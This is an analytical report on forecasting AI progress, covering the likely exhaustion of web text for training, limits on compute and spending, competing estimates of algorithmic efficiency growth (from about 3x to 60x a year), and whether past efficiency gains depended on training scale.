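One estimate of the stock of web text starts from Google's index, which it puts at about 250 billion pages with 7,000 bytes of text each. At about 4 bytes per token, that is 440 trillion tokens. The full simulation gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10–40% of this text is good enough to train on, but developers can train on that part several times. After both adjustments, the effective stock is around 400 trillion tokens.

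The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4x a year. At that rate, they would reach the full stock of 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years. Villalobos and colleagues also allowed for slower growth in compute, and their median estimate for when training sets would reach that size was 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. The date would come about a year earlier if developers trained smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. A compute-optimal training run on the whole stock would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4.

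New writing won't close the gap, since web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows 4x a year, according to figures cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Private messages and closed social networks might hold two more such stocks, but using them would be a grave violation of privacy, and Villalobos and colleagues think it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

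Developers can instead get more from the text they have. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises research showing that up to four passes over the same text work almost as well as new text, but that further passes add little. Kim and colleagues found that too many passes make a model worse, because it starts to memorise. They countered this by penalising large parameter values much more strongly, and by averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. Working with 200 million tokens of web text, they estimate that their best recipe would need about a fifth as much data as the standard one to perform equally well. They predict that the advantage will persist at larger scales, but the largest training sets are at least 50,000 times the size of theirs.

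A model can also write its own training text. The usual worry is model collapse, in which repeated training on unconstrained synthetic text wears away the rarer parts of human language. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) warns of this and argues for tying synthetic text closely to real sources. Careful use of synthetic text can help. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) used only 50 billion tokens of real text for training runs of up to a trillion tokens, and compared the result with simply repeating the real text at equal compute. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which builds on that work, reports improvement beyond what the original text provided.

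The most promising substitute for human-written text is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, because it needs no human-written answers. Chan and colleagues point out that AI research suits this method unusually well, because an AI agent can make a change, run it and see whether it helped, whereas biologists often have to wait for slower and noisier experiments. A shortage of text might therefore hold back AI systems in many fields while hardly affecting their skill at AI research, which matters most for the feedback loop. That argument is weaker for ideas that can be tested only in very large training runs, where each check is expensive. Good problems are also scarce, and someone has to write or generate them.

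Nearly all these substitutes use extra compute, either to train several models or to generate text and attempts. They suit a developer whose compute is growing faster than its text. If the stock of chips were fixed, they would use compute that the developer also wants for other work.

### When money and chips run short

Epoch AI expects on its trends page that growth in compute, power and spending will continue through 2030. It is less confident about the leading developers in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production.

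Keeping compute growing at 4x a year would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Data on power capacity suggests a milder slowdown in the near term. OpenAI's capacity tripled each year to reach 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If its forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027 means 12, growth would slow to about 2.5x a year.

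*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030 to estimate how long a compute slowdown would delay gains in time horizons (the length of task a model can complete). It assumes that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute, so if compute went from doubling twice a year to doubling once, horizons that had doubled every four months would double every eight. This assumption is pessimistic if AI researchers could speed up software progress on existing chips.

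### Progress with and without more compute

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 80–90% of the performance differences between frontier models on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold across its sample. If that is right, rapid past progress is weak evidence of what researchers can do without more chips. But the share can't be that high in every period, because the best models improved a great deal from GPT-4 to GPT-5 while their training compute hardly grew. Experiments and run-time reasoning did use much more compute than before.

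The same paper found that among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others. This may be the more relevant finding for a software intelligence explosion, since it shows how much models can differ because of methods alone when compute is modest.

A developer with a fixed stock of chips could train larger models for a while by taking compute from other uses. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Running all of them for 90 days at 40% utilisation would provide about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4 used. If training compute grows 5x a year, a tenfold increase is less than a year and a half of growth. OpenAI would also have to stop its experiments and stop serving customers for those three months.

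## Estimating the growth of algorithmic efficiency

To measure progress in algorithms, analysts estimate how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same performance. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites published estimates for language models that range from about 3x to 60x a year. A hundredfold saving takes just over four years at 3x a year and less than 14 months at 60x. The estimates differ partly because of statistical noise and partly because the methods measure different things.

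### Retraining to a fixed score

The most direct method is to retrain old and new models to the same score and count the operations each one used. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020, using the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, as the target. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they re-implemented 15 open-source models and found that the compute required had fallen by a factor of 44. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) dates this fall to 2012 to 2019 and puts the pace at a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, or about 1.7x a year.

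Retraining gives clean measurements, but the estimate depends on the performance target. An old method can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so newer methods seem to have added little. For a hard target, the old method might need an enormous amount of compute, and nearly all the progress looks algorithmic. The estimate also varies by task. *Algorithmic progress in language models* notes that Hernandez and Brown also found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute, a gain of almost 4x a year.

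A later statistical study of image classifiers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 9 months (95% interval: 4 to 25 months), according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). This is equivalent to efficiency growing 2.5x a year.

### Adding time to the scaling law

*Algorithmic progress in language models* avoids choosing a single target. Researchers from Epoch AI and MIT collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on standard samples of text, and fitted one formula to them. They started from Hoffmann's scaling law and let both error terms shrink over time:

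L = (A/N^α) · e^(−at) + (B/D^β) · e^(−dt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and the constants a and d describe how quickly better methods reduce the errors caused by having few parameters and little data. The team left out E, the loss of a perfect predictor, because their data were too noisy to estimate it precisely, and they checked that leaving it out made no practical difference.

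To convert a into an efficiency gain, we can calculate how many years of better methods have the same effect as doubling the number of parameters, N. Doubling N multiplies the first term by 2^−α, and T years of progress multiply it by e^(−aT). These are equal when T = (α/a) · ln 2. The calculation for data, D, is the same. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the two rates add. If better methods had the same effect as doubling both parameters and data every 17 months, the compute needed would halve every 8.5 months.

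The team compared around 90 versions of the formula by how well each one predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is equivalent to 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x). The "3x a year" in many forecasts comes from this estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2x to 6x from a 2024 study.

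Algorithmic efficiency gains are hard to estimate mainly because compute and methods improved together, which makes it hard to tell which one lowered the loss. The trend implies a total gain of 22,000x between 2014 and 2023, but no comparison in the data shows a gain of 10,000x or more. The team also estimated that larger models and datasets brought 60–95% of the improvement in performance, leaving 5–40% for algorithms.

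Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, has since reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI and acknowledges its weaknesses. On updated data, the 95% interval widens to between 1.5x and 64x a year. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which Ho calls clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that because of this assumption, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than estimated. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also argues that many of the measured gains may come from growth in compute, because some innovations save more compute at larger scales (see the next section).

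### Using a capability index

Loss on a sample of text is a poor guide to whether a model can write software, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses these problems by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that the score rises along an S-shaped curve as C − D increases, reaching 50% when the two are equal. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, through other models that took both tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with a different scale. On the original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

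To separate compute from algorithms, the team used a straight-line relationship:

C = k · ln(F) + b

F is training compute in FLOP. The slope k is how much capability a model gains from more compute when methods stay the same, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability C with exp(Δb/k) times less compute.

Finding k requires models that differ in compute but share the same training recipe. Only three families, all from Meta, had enough public data, and each has four models. The table shows the calculation for each family.

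| Family used to find k | k | Δb per year | Δb/k | Yearly gain, exp(Δb/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 1.67 | 5.3x |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 1.30 | 3.7x |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 3.33 | 28x |

Ho and colleagues report these gains as 5x, 4x and 20x. The 20x figure differs from the table because k and Δb are rounded here, and rounding affects the result noticeably when k is this low. Averaging the three slopes gives k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, for a central estimate of 6x a year. The intervals for the separate families range from 1x to 50x.

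An error in k affects the estimate twice. Suppose capability grows by 0.59 units a year while compute grows 5x. Compute accounts for k · ln(5) of that growth, and Δb is the rest. With k = 0.18, compute accounts for 0.29 units, leaving 0.30 for algorithms. A lower k makes Δb larger, and the formula then divides Δb by that lower k. Lowering k from 0.18 to 0.16 raises the estimated yearly gain from 5.3x to 8x, and lowering it to 0.12 raises the estimate to 27x. Ho and colleagues distrust the low slope of the LLaMA 3.1 family but found no strong reason to exclude it.

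The same data can be used to estimate how much capability would grow if training compute stayed fixed. This growth, Δb, varies only from 0.26 to 0.40 units across the three families, while the efficiency gain varies from 4x to 20x. The central value of 0.3 units is a little over half of the 0.55 units that the best models gained each year. Δb may be more useful than the efficiency gain for studying a software intelligence explosion, but it is also uncertain (0.1 to 0.5 units), and it comes from years when developers had increasing amounts of compute for experiments.

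Other reasonable choices give higher or lower estimates. Ho and colleagues got 9x a year when they followed the models with the best methods for their compute instead of the most capable models. When they estimated k from all models together, they got only 2.7x to 3.5x. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gave 20x.

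### Catching up with the frontier

A simpler approach is to pick a capability level and track the least compute anyone has used to reach it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies this to models from 2023 to 2025. Its author, Aaron Scher, took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, in steps of five points, he drew a line through the successive record holders. The median slope was a 16x reduction in compute per year. An average that gave more weight to levels with more data was 57x, which he rounds to 60x.

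Estimates for individual capability levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year. The highest comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using a great deal of compute, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with much less. Algorithms did not improve that much in a week. Ho and colleagues give a more extreme example. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Naively extending that fivefold monthly gain over a year gives a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million.

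A critic suspected that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model accounted for the whole result. Scher repeated the analysis without them, and the average fell to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. He also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is an efficiency gain of roughly 40x a year. However, the newer model was a reasoning model that wrote much longer answers and cost more to run, which offset part of the saving in training.

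Ho and colleagues had tried nearly the same method and found a median of about 10x, with a range of 2x to 400x. They considered it unreliable and put it in an appendix. Scher replied that the method Ho and colleagues prefer has no more data behind it, since it estimates k from only 12 models. Allowing for the weaknesses of his own method, he puts the rate at 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. His critic still thought Scher's method overestimates progress but agreed that 3x is too low for this kind of progress. Scher and his critic made similar forecasts of how much the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall over the following year, 20-fold and 13-fold.

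Scher measures *catch-up progress*, which is how quickly developers reduce the compute needed for something a model can already do. A forecast of self-improvement depends more on *frontier progress*, which is how much the best available capability would rise with better methods if compute stayed constant. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires comparison with a model that no one has trained. For example, to find out how much better today's methods are than those of 2020 at today's scale, someone would have to train a huge model with the 2020 methods.

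Catching up can be faster because followers know that the goal is achievable, and sometimes how the leader achieved it. They can also train a smaller model to imitate the outputs of the leader's model, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT model with 3% of the training compute. Analysts usually count only the smaller model's compute, so they record an efficiency gain of more than 30x, even though the smaller model could not have been made without the larger one.

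Distillation can also replace compute-intensive reinforcement learning. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Qwen team compared the two on a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning scored 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours, while distillation scored 74.4% after 1,800.

If AI researchers had a fixed stock of chips, distillation would help them produce versions of existing models that take less compute to run, so they could run more copies. But ordinary distillation doesn't give a model capabilities that its teacher lacks. A catch-up rate of 60x a year is therefore poor evidence that the best model would improve as if its training compute had grown 60-fold.

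Distilled models are hard to exclude from the data because developers often don't say how they trained a model. Ho thinks even OpenAI's o3, a leading model when it appeared, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Including the known distilled models changed the Rosetta Stone estimate only slightly, from about 6x a year to about 5x.

### Falling prices

Developers publish prices even when they keep training compute secret, so analysts also track the price of a fixed level of capability. The price of matching GPT-3.5 on the MMLU exam fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, or about 17x a year, according to figures in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*. Epoch AI found that prices fell 9x to 900x a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Scher found a median fall of 37x a year in the price per token.

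These figures are weak evidence about training efficiency. Suppose a price falls to a tenth in one year. Cheaper chips might account for a factor of 1.5 and a cut in the seller's profit margin for another factor of 2. The remaining factor of 3.3 could come from replacing the model with a smaller one trained on far more text. If the new model took more compute to train than the old one, training efficiency fell even though the price dropped tenfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that spending 10 to 100 times as much on training cuts running costs by about a factor of 10.

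Prices per token can also mislead because reasoning models use many more tokens for each answer. In a 2025 study that Scher cites, Hans Gundlach and colleagues instead calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark. For a given score, this cost fell only 5x to 10x a year. When they included only models that anyone may download and host, to limit the effect of changing profit margins, and adjusted for falling hardware prices, the remaining decline was about 3x a year.

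This figure is close to the pretraining estimate, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* interprets as a sign that the two kinds of measurement agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical forum post from 2026, regards the similarity as a coincidence and attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation. The sceptical interpretation seems safer, because developers can trade training costs against running costs, so the two growth rates could be similar without having a common cause.

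### What else the estimates count

Much of what the studies call algorithmic progress may be progress in data. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency grew 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two designs are fairly similar. He suspects that better data explain a large part of the difference. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now they select and rewrite text, generate more with other models, and spend billions of dollars on data, including tasks for reinforcement learning.

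A small example makes it possible to guess at the proportions. In early 2026, training nanochat, an open-source model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, cost $73, and it matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests how this 600-fold saving might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor over seven years | Per year |
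|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 1.3x |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x | 1.3x |
| Code that uses the chips more fully | 2.5x | 1.1x |
| Better data | 8x | 1.3x |

The factors are guesses by an author who says he has never trained a language model. If they are roughly right, algorithms and data together produced a 40x saving, or 1.7x a year, and algorithms alone produced much less. This is hard to reconcile with the 700-fold fall in training compute that Cunningham and colleagues report for matching GPT-2's loss over the same years, although loss and task scores measure different things.

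Whether better data should count as algorithmic progress depends on the purpose of the estimate. The source of a gain hardly matters for predicting what the next model will be able to do, but it matters a great deal for predicting what AI systems could achieve as researchers. These systems might generate and select training data themselves, so progress in data could continue or speed up. But if the gains came from paying human experts to write examples, adding more AI researchers would not automatically produce more examples.

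According to the same forum post, some efficiency gains may be double-counted. Suppose a company buys more chips, and utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because the chips must exchange more data. If its engineers then restore utilisation to 60%, they might report a 1.5x gain in efficiency. But an outsider who multiplied the number of chips by the usual 60% has already counted the extra operations as growth in compute. According to the post, this probably explains part of the 4x annual efficiency gain that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025.

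Training aimed at particular benchmarks can also inflate the estimates. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers publish their scores with benchmarks on which they don't. Models appeared 0.12 capability units better on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance. If even this small a bias affected only newer models, analysts converting capability into compute would see an apparent efficiency gain of exp(0.12/0.168), or about 2x.

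Finally, the estimates differ in how much post-training they include. The 2024 study covered only pretraining, while the later ones include some gains from post-training. Nobody outside the AI companies has enough data on post-training compute to measure the trend properly. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3x a year for post-training, without explaining it. Multiplying this by 3x for pretraining gives 9x a year.

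The years a study covers matter for the same reason. If the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning models is spread over two years, it multiplies measured efficiency growth by about 3 in each of those years and has no effect on growth afterwards. Scher's data cover such a period, so his estimate could be accurate for 2023 to 2025 but too high for later years.

### Comparing the estimates

Ho's own best guess, counting all training compute and post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli Lifland settled on 6.3x a year after finding that most estimates based on text prediction and two exams fell between 2.5x and 3.5x. As a cross-check, Ho compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much newer OpenAI model that used about the same training compute and scored far higher on MMLU. That comparison gives 2x to 5x a year.

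Catch-up rates and raw prices are the least relevant estimates for judging what researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips. The other estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3x a year for pretraining, and perhaps 6x to 10x once post-training is included. Forecasters who use these rates to estimate the returns to research should include the full uncertainty in their results.

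| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7x | Compute to train an image classifier to AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7x (1.8x–6.3x) | Pretraining compute for a fixed loss on text, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x (1x–50x) | Training compute for a fixed capability, judged from the most capable models |
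| Scher | 16x–60x | Least training compute to match an earlier model, 2023–2025, including distillation |
| Gundlach and colleagues, benchmark cost | 5x–10x | Price of running a benchmark at a fixed score |
| Gundlach and colleagues, adjusted cost | 3x | The same for downloadable models, with hardware prices removed |
| Epoch AI, raw prices | 9x–900x | Price of a fixed capability, including cheaper chips and changes in profit margins |
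| Lifland's best guess | 6.3x | Judgement based on several earlier estimates |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10x (2x–50x) | Training compute for a fixed capability, including post-training |

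## Testing whether efficiency gains depend on scale

An estimate such as 3x a year describes algorithmic efficiency with a single number, but some methods save a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones. What a developer with a fixed stock of chips could achieve depends partly on how much past progress came from these methods.

### How one idea can look like steady progress

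Suppose two methods reach the same loss at some small budget, and let C be training compute as a multiple of that budget. The loss above the floor E is proportional to C^(−a) with the old method and C^(−1.1a) with the new one, so the new scaling exponent is 1.1 times the old. The old method needs compute C^1.1 to match a new-method model trained with compute C, so the new method saves a factor of C^0.1.

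| Compute, relative to the budget where the methods tie | Compute the old method would need | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 10^4 | 10^4.4 | 2.5x |
| 10^8 | 10^8.8 | 6.3x |

If training compute grows 4.2x a year, the saving grows by a factor of 4.2^0.1, or about 15% a year. An analyst who compares each year's models with the old method will record steady algorithmic progress, even though researchers had no new ideas after the first. The saving stops growing once compute stops growing.

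An innovation is scale-dependent if the factor by which it reduces compute changes with scale. A scale-independent innovation would, for example, save 2x at both 10^15 and 10^25 FLOP.

### Removing innovations one at a time

In November 2025, a team at MIT published *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which tried to trace the 22,000x gain that the 2.7x-a-year trend implies to particular innovations. The team started with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with its predecessor. They measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That is a very easy target (a model at that loss typically gives the correct token a probability of 0.5%), but it was the lowest loss every version could reach.

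| Innovation | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) | 1.17x |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | 1.44x |
| Rescaling values before each layer's computation instead of after it | 1.87x |
| A simpler formula for that rescaling | 1.09x |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05x |
| Adam, a newer rule for adjusting parameters | 1.7x–1.9x |

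Some of these gains overlap. Multiplying them predicts that a transformer with 2017-style activation, position encoding, rescaling and learning-rate schedule would need 3.4 times the compute of the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will therefore overestimate the total.

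The team's removal experiments together accounted for an efficiency gain of less than 10x. Using other papers, the team estimated that innovations it couldn't test added less than another 10x. The total was under 100x, while the trend implied 22,000x.

### LSTMs against transformers

To test whether the gains grow with scale, the team then compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading text architecture before 2017. An LSTM must process a text one token at a time, whereas a transformer processes all the tokens in parallel and relates each one directly to the others.

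The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 11 million. The training runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, with every LSTM run below 10^17. To reach the same loss, the transformer needed 6 times less compute than the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

A 2026 revision of the paper gives these fitted curves, where C is training compute in FLOP:

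- **Modern transformer:** L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093
- **LSTM:** L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

The ratio of the exponents is 1.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. Extending both curves to 10^23 FLOP gives a compute saving of roughly 8,000x.

Later improvements to the transformer hardly changed its scaling exponent. It was 0.089 with 2017-style components and 0.093 with modern ones, a difference the team treats as negligible. That is reasonable within the range they tested, but they extrapolate much further. If the difference is real, two designs that are equally efficient at 10^15 FLOP would differ by about 2x in compute efficiency at 10^23 FLOP.

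### How much the two large changes explain

The other scale-dependent improvement was the switch from Kaplan's advice on model size to Hoffmann's. The team ran no experiments on this switch. They calculated the loss from following each rule, assuming that Hoffmann's formula is correct. The rules do about equally well between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, then diverge. At 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which the paper takes as typical of notable models in 2025, Hoffmann's rule reduces the compute needed by nearly 10x.

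The original version of the paper breaks down the progress from 2017 to 2025 as follows.

| Change | Saving at 2 × 10^23 FLOP | Doublings of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's rule | 846x | 9.7 |
| From Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | nearly 10x | 3.3 |
| All the other innovations | about 2.5x | 1.3 |
| Total | 21,400x | 14.4 |

The paper's headline claim is that two changes account for 91% of the gains, measured in doublings. For the period ending in 2023, the same method gives a total gain of 6,930x, of which the scale-dependent changes account for 89%. The team set out to explain a gain of 22,000x, so a factor of about 3 remains, which might come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small innovations. The 2026 revision lowers the total to 3,360x, which doubles the unexplained factor.

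These results also mean that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline used for comparison. A series of transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design, with more compute each year, appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs. The same series shows no progress when compared with ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at 2x.

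### Which advances needed large compute

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already asked which past advances needed large compute to be useful. They called an advance compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at low compute but helps a great deal at high compute. They sorted innovations mostly by reading the literature, then tested several on a reduced version of GPT-2. Henry Josephson, one of the team, gives the model's size as 165 million parameters in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), which describes the work for a wider audience.

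Three compute-independent advances (layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention) together reduced the compute needed at this size by a factor of 3.5. The compute-dependent ones had little effect or made the model worse. The team estimated their value at scale from published results. The original transformer, for example, matched the best earlier English-to-French translation model with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10^19. Sanderson and colleagues used this and a larger comparison to estimate the transformer's gain at 20x to 50x. They estimate about 7x for mixture-of-experts designs and 5x to 7x for sparse attention, which relates each token to only some of the others. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gains to compute-dependent advances.

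That percentage is only a rough guess. The team sorted some techniques by whether developers had used them in small models or only in large ones, a choice that may reflect fashion or memory limits. FlashAttention makes training faster without reducing the number of operations, so some of the 3.5x isn't a saving in training compute as defined here.

The two studies disagree about the transformer, which is the most important case. Josephson says it has little or no benefit at small scale, but the MIT team measured a 6x compute saving at about 10^15 FLOP. One H100 chip at 40% utilisation performs that many operations in 2.5 seconds. If the MIT result is right, researchers with very little compute could have discovered that transformers were better than LSTMs, but they would have needed more compute, or a fitted scaling law, to learn how much better.

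### If compute stopped growing

These findings suggest two reasons to doubt a software intelligence explosion. One is that existing scale-dependent gains would stop growing if compute stayed fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* recalculates the MIT figures for a developer who had stayed at 10^18 FLOP since 2017. The gain by 2025 falls from 21,400x to 155x, and efficiency doubles every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of this smaller gain comes from the switch to transformers. A developer who already had transformers and the right balance of model size and data would have gained only 2.5x in eight years, or about 12% a year.

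The other reason is that researchers might fail to notice new scale-dependent ideas. An idea whose saving grows as C^0.1 looks worthless at the budget where it ties with the old method, yet it saves 2.5x in a run 10,000 times as large. In his February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho writes that training on human feedback and training for reasoning would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. The opposite mistake is also possible. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

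Researchers can also train models of several sizes with each method and compare how quickly loss falls as compute grows, instead of judging an idea at a single size. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* for transformers that gain extra layers partway through training. At 10^20 FLOP, these models needed 1.55x less compute than standard transformers. The team then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with 8 times the largest compute budget used in the fit. Its loss matched the fitted curve's prediction, and the compute saving rose to 1.8x.

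Chen and colleagues think that earlier studies may have missed the effect because they didn't find the best settings for each architecture at each size. Automated researchers could do this laborious tuning, though the extra runs would use compute. The largest run in the fit used about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute behind Grok 4, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could run a great many experiments of this size. The gain grows slowly with compute. Chen's team projects a 2.7x saving at 10^25 FLOP, so a 100,000-fold increase in compute would less than double the gain.

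Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of automated AI research, made a similar objection to Josephson's argument. He pointed out that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even as frontier-scale runs have become rarer. Josephson called this a fair point but replied that leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many compute-dependent effects. If so, a laboratory may already have enough compute to find the next such advance. A fixed stock of chips would then limit the number of ideas researchers can test more than the kinds of ideas they can find.

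### Weaknesses in the evidence

The MIT result depends on a very long extrapolation. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, and the paper extends their curve by a factor of about a million. The 2026 revision shows that the total of 3,360x could be anywhere from 485x to about 36,000x if the gap between the transformer and LSTM exponents were 25% larger or smaller, with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held at its measured value. The claim that most of the measured progress was scale-dependent still holds under these changes.

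The LSTM may also have had poor settings. When the team switched off dropout, a standard technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, the loss of one LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers but hardly any time on LSTMs, so better training methods might narrow the gap. But Kaplan's team also found that transformers scale better than LSTMs, because they make better use of long texts. The MIT experiments may have understated this advantage by using passages of only 128 tokens. No one appears to have published a direct replication as of October 2026.

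The gain from Hoffmann's rule looks too large because the calculation assumes that developers had followed Kaplan's rule exactly. At Gopher's compute budget, Kaplan's rule would have meant about 800 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as Gopher had. By the paper's formula, switching from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's at that budget saves about 14x in compute, but switching from the balance Gopher's developers chose saves only about 5x.

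The 2x figure for mixture-of-experts designs is probably too low. Forethought cites two studies that put the gain at 7x at 10^22 FLOP and 20x at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but both studies found that the gain grows with compute. A higher figure would make the scale-dependent share of progress even larger.

Neither the MIT team nor Sanderson's ran experiments on better data, which may let small models improve greatly without any new architecture. The MIT team concludes that algorithmic progress for small models has been far slower than people assumed. Yet *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that the compute needed to reach modest scores on a knowledge exam fell by up to 8,000x, with the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier. Both findings can be true if the exam gains came largely from data and from imitating larger models, which experiments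 on architecture alone wouldn't detect. Gains from data can also depend on scale, but sometimes they shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped at low compute but became unnecessary at high compute.

Both teams also left out post-training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on reasoning probably depends strongly on scale, because a small model that almost never solves a problem gives the training nothing to reinforce. Khatri found that a larger model had a much higher ceiling, which fits this view. But nobody has measured how the compute saved by reinforcement learning changes with scale.

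### The effect on forecasts

Ho thinks the net effect on the chance of a software intelligence explosion isn't clear. Many forecasts assume that efficiency grows 3x a year, and his best guess of 10x would make research look more productive and an explosion more likely. But those forecasts also overstate the chance of an explosion by ignoring scale dependence. The previous year's gains came without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explain them more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do, so the compute bottleneck may be weaker than those algorithms would imply.

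Forethought gives another reason why past progress at fixed compute may overstate or understate future progress. If each new level of compute makes different algorithms worthwhile, what researchers could find at 10^18 FLOP is weak evidence of what they could find at 10^27 or 10^32. A laboratory that stopped growing at a very high level of compute could still benefit fully, at that level, from any new scale-dependent idea. The record contains only two large ideas of this kind, one of which corrected a mistake, so we can't use it to estimate how often they turn up.

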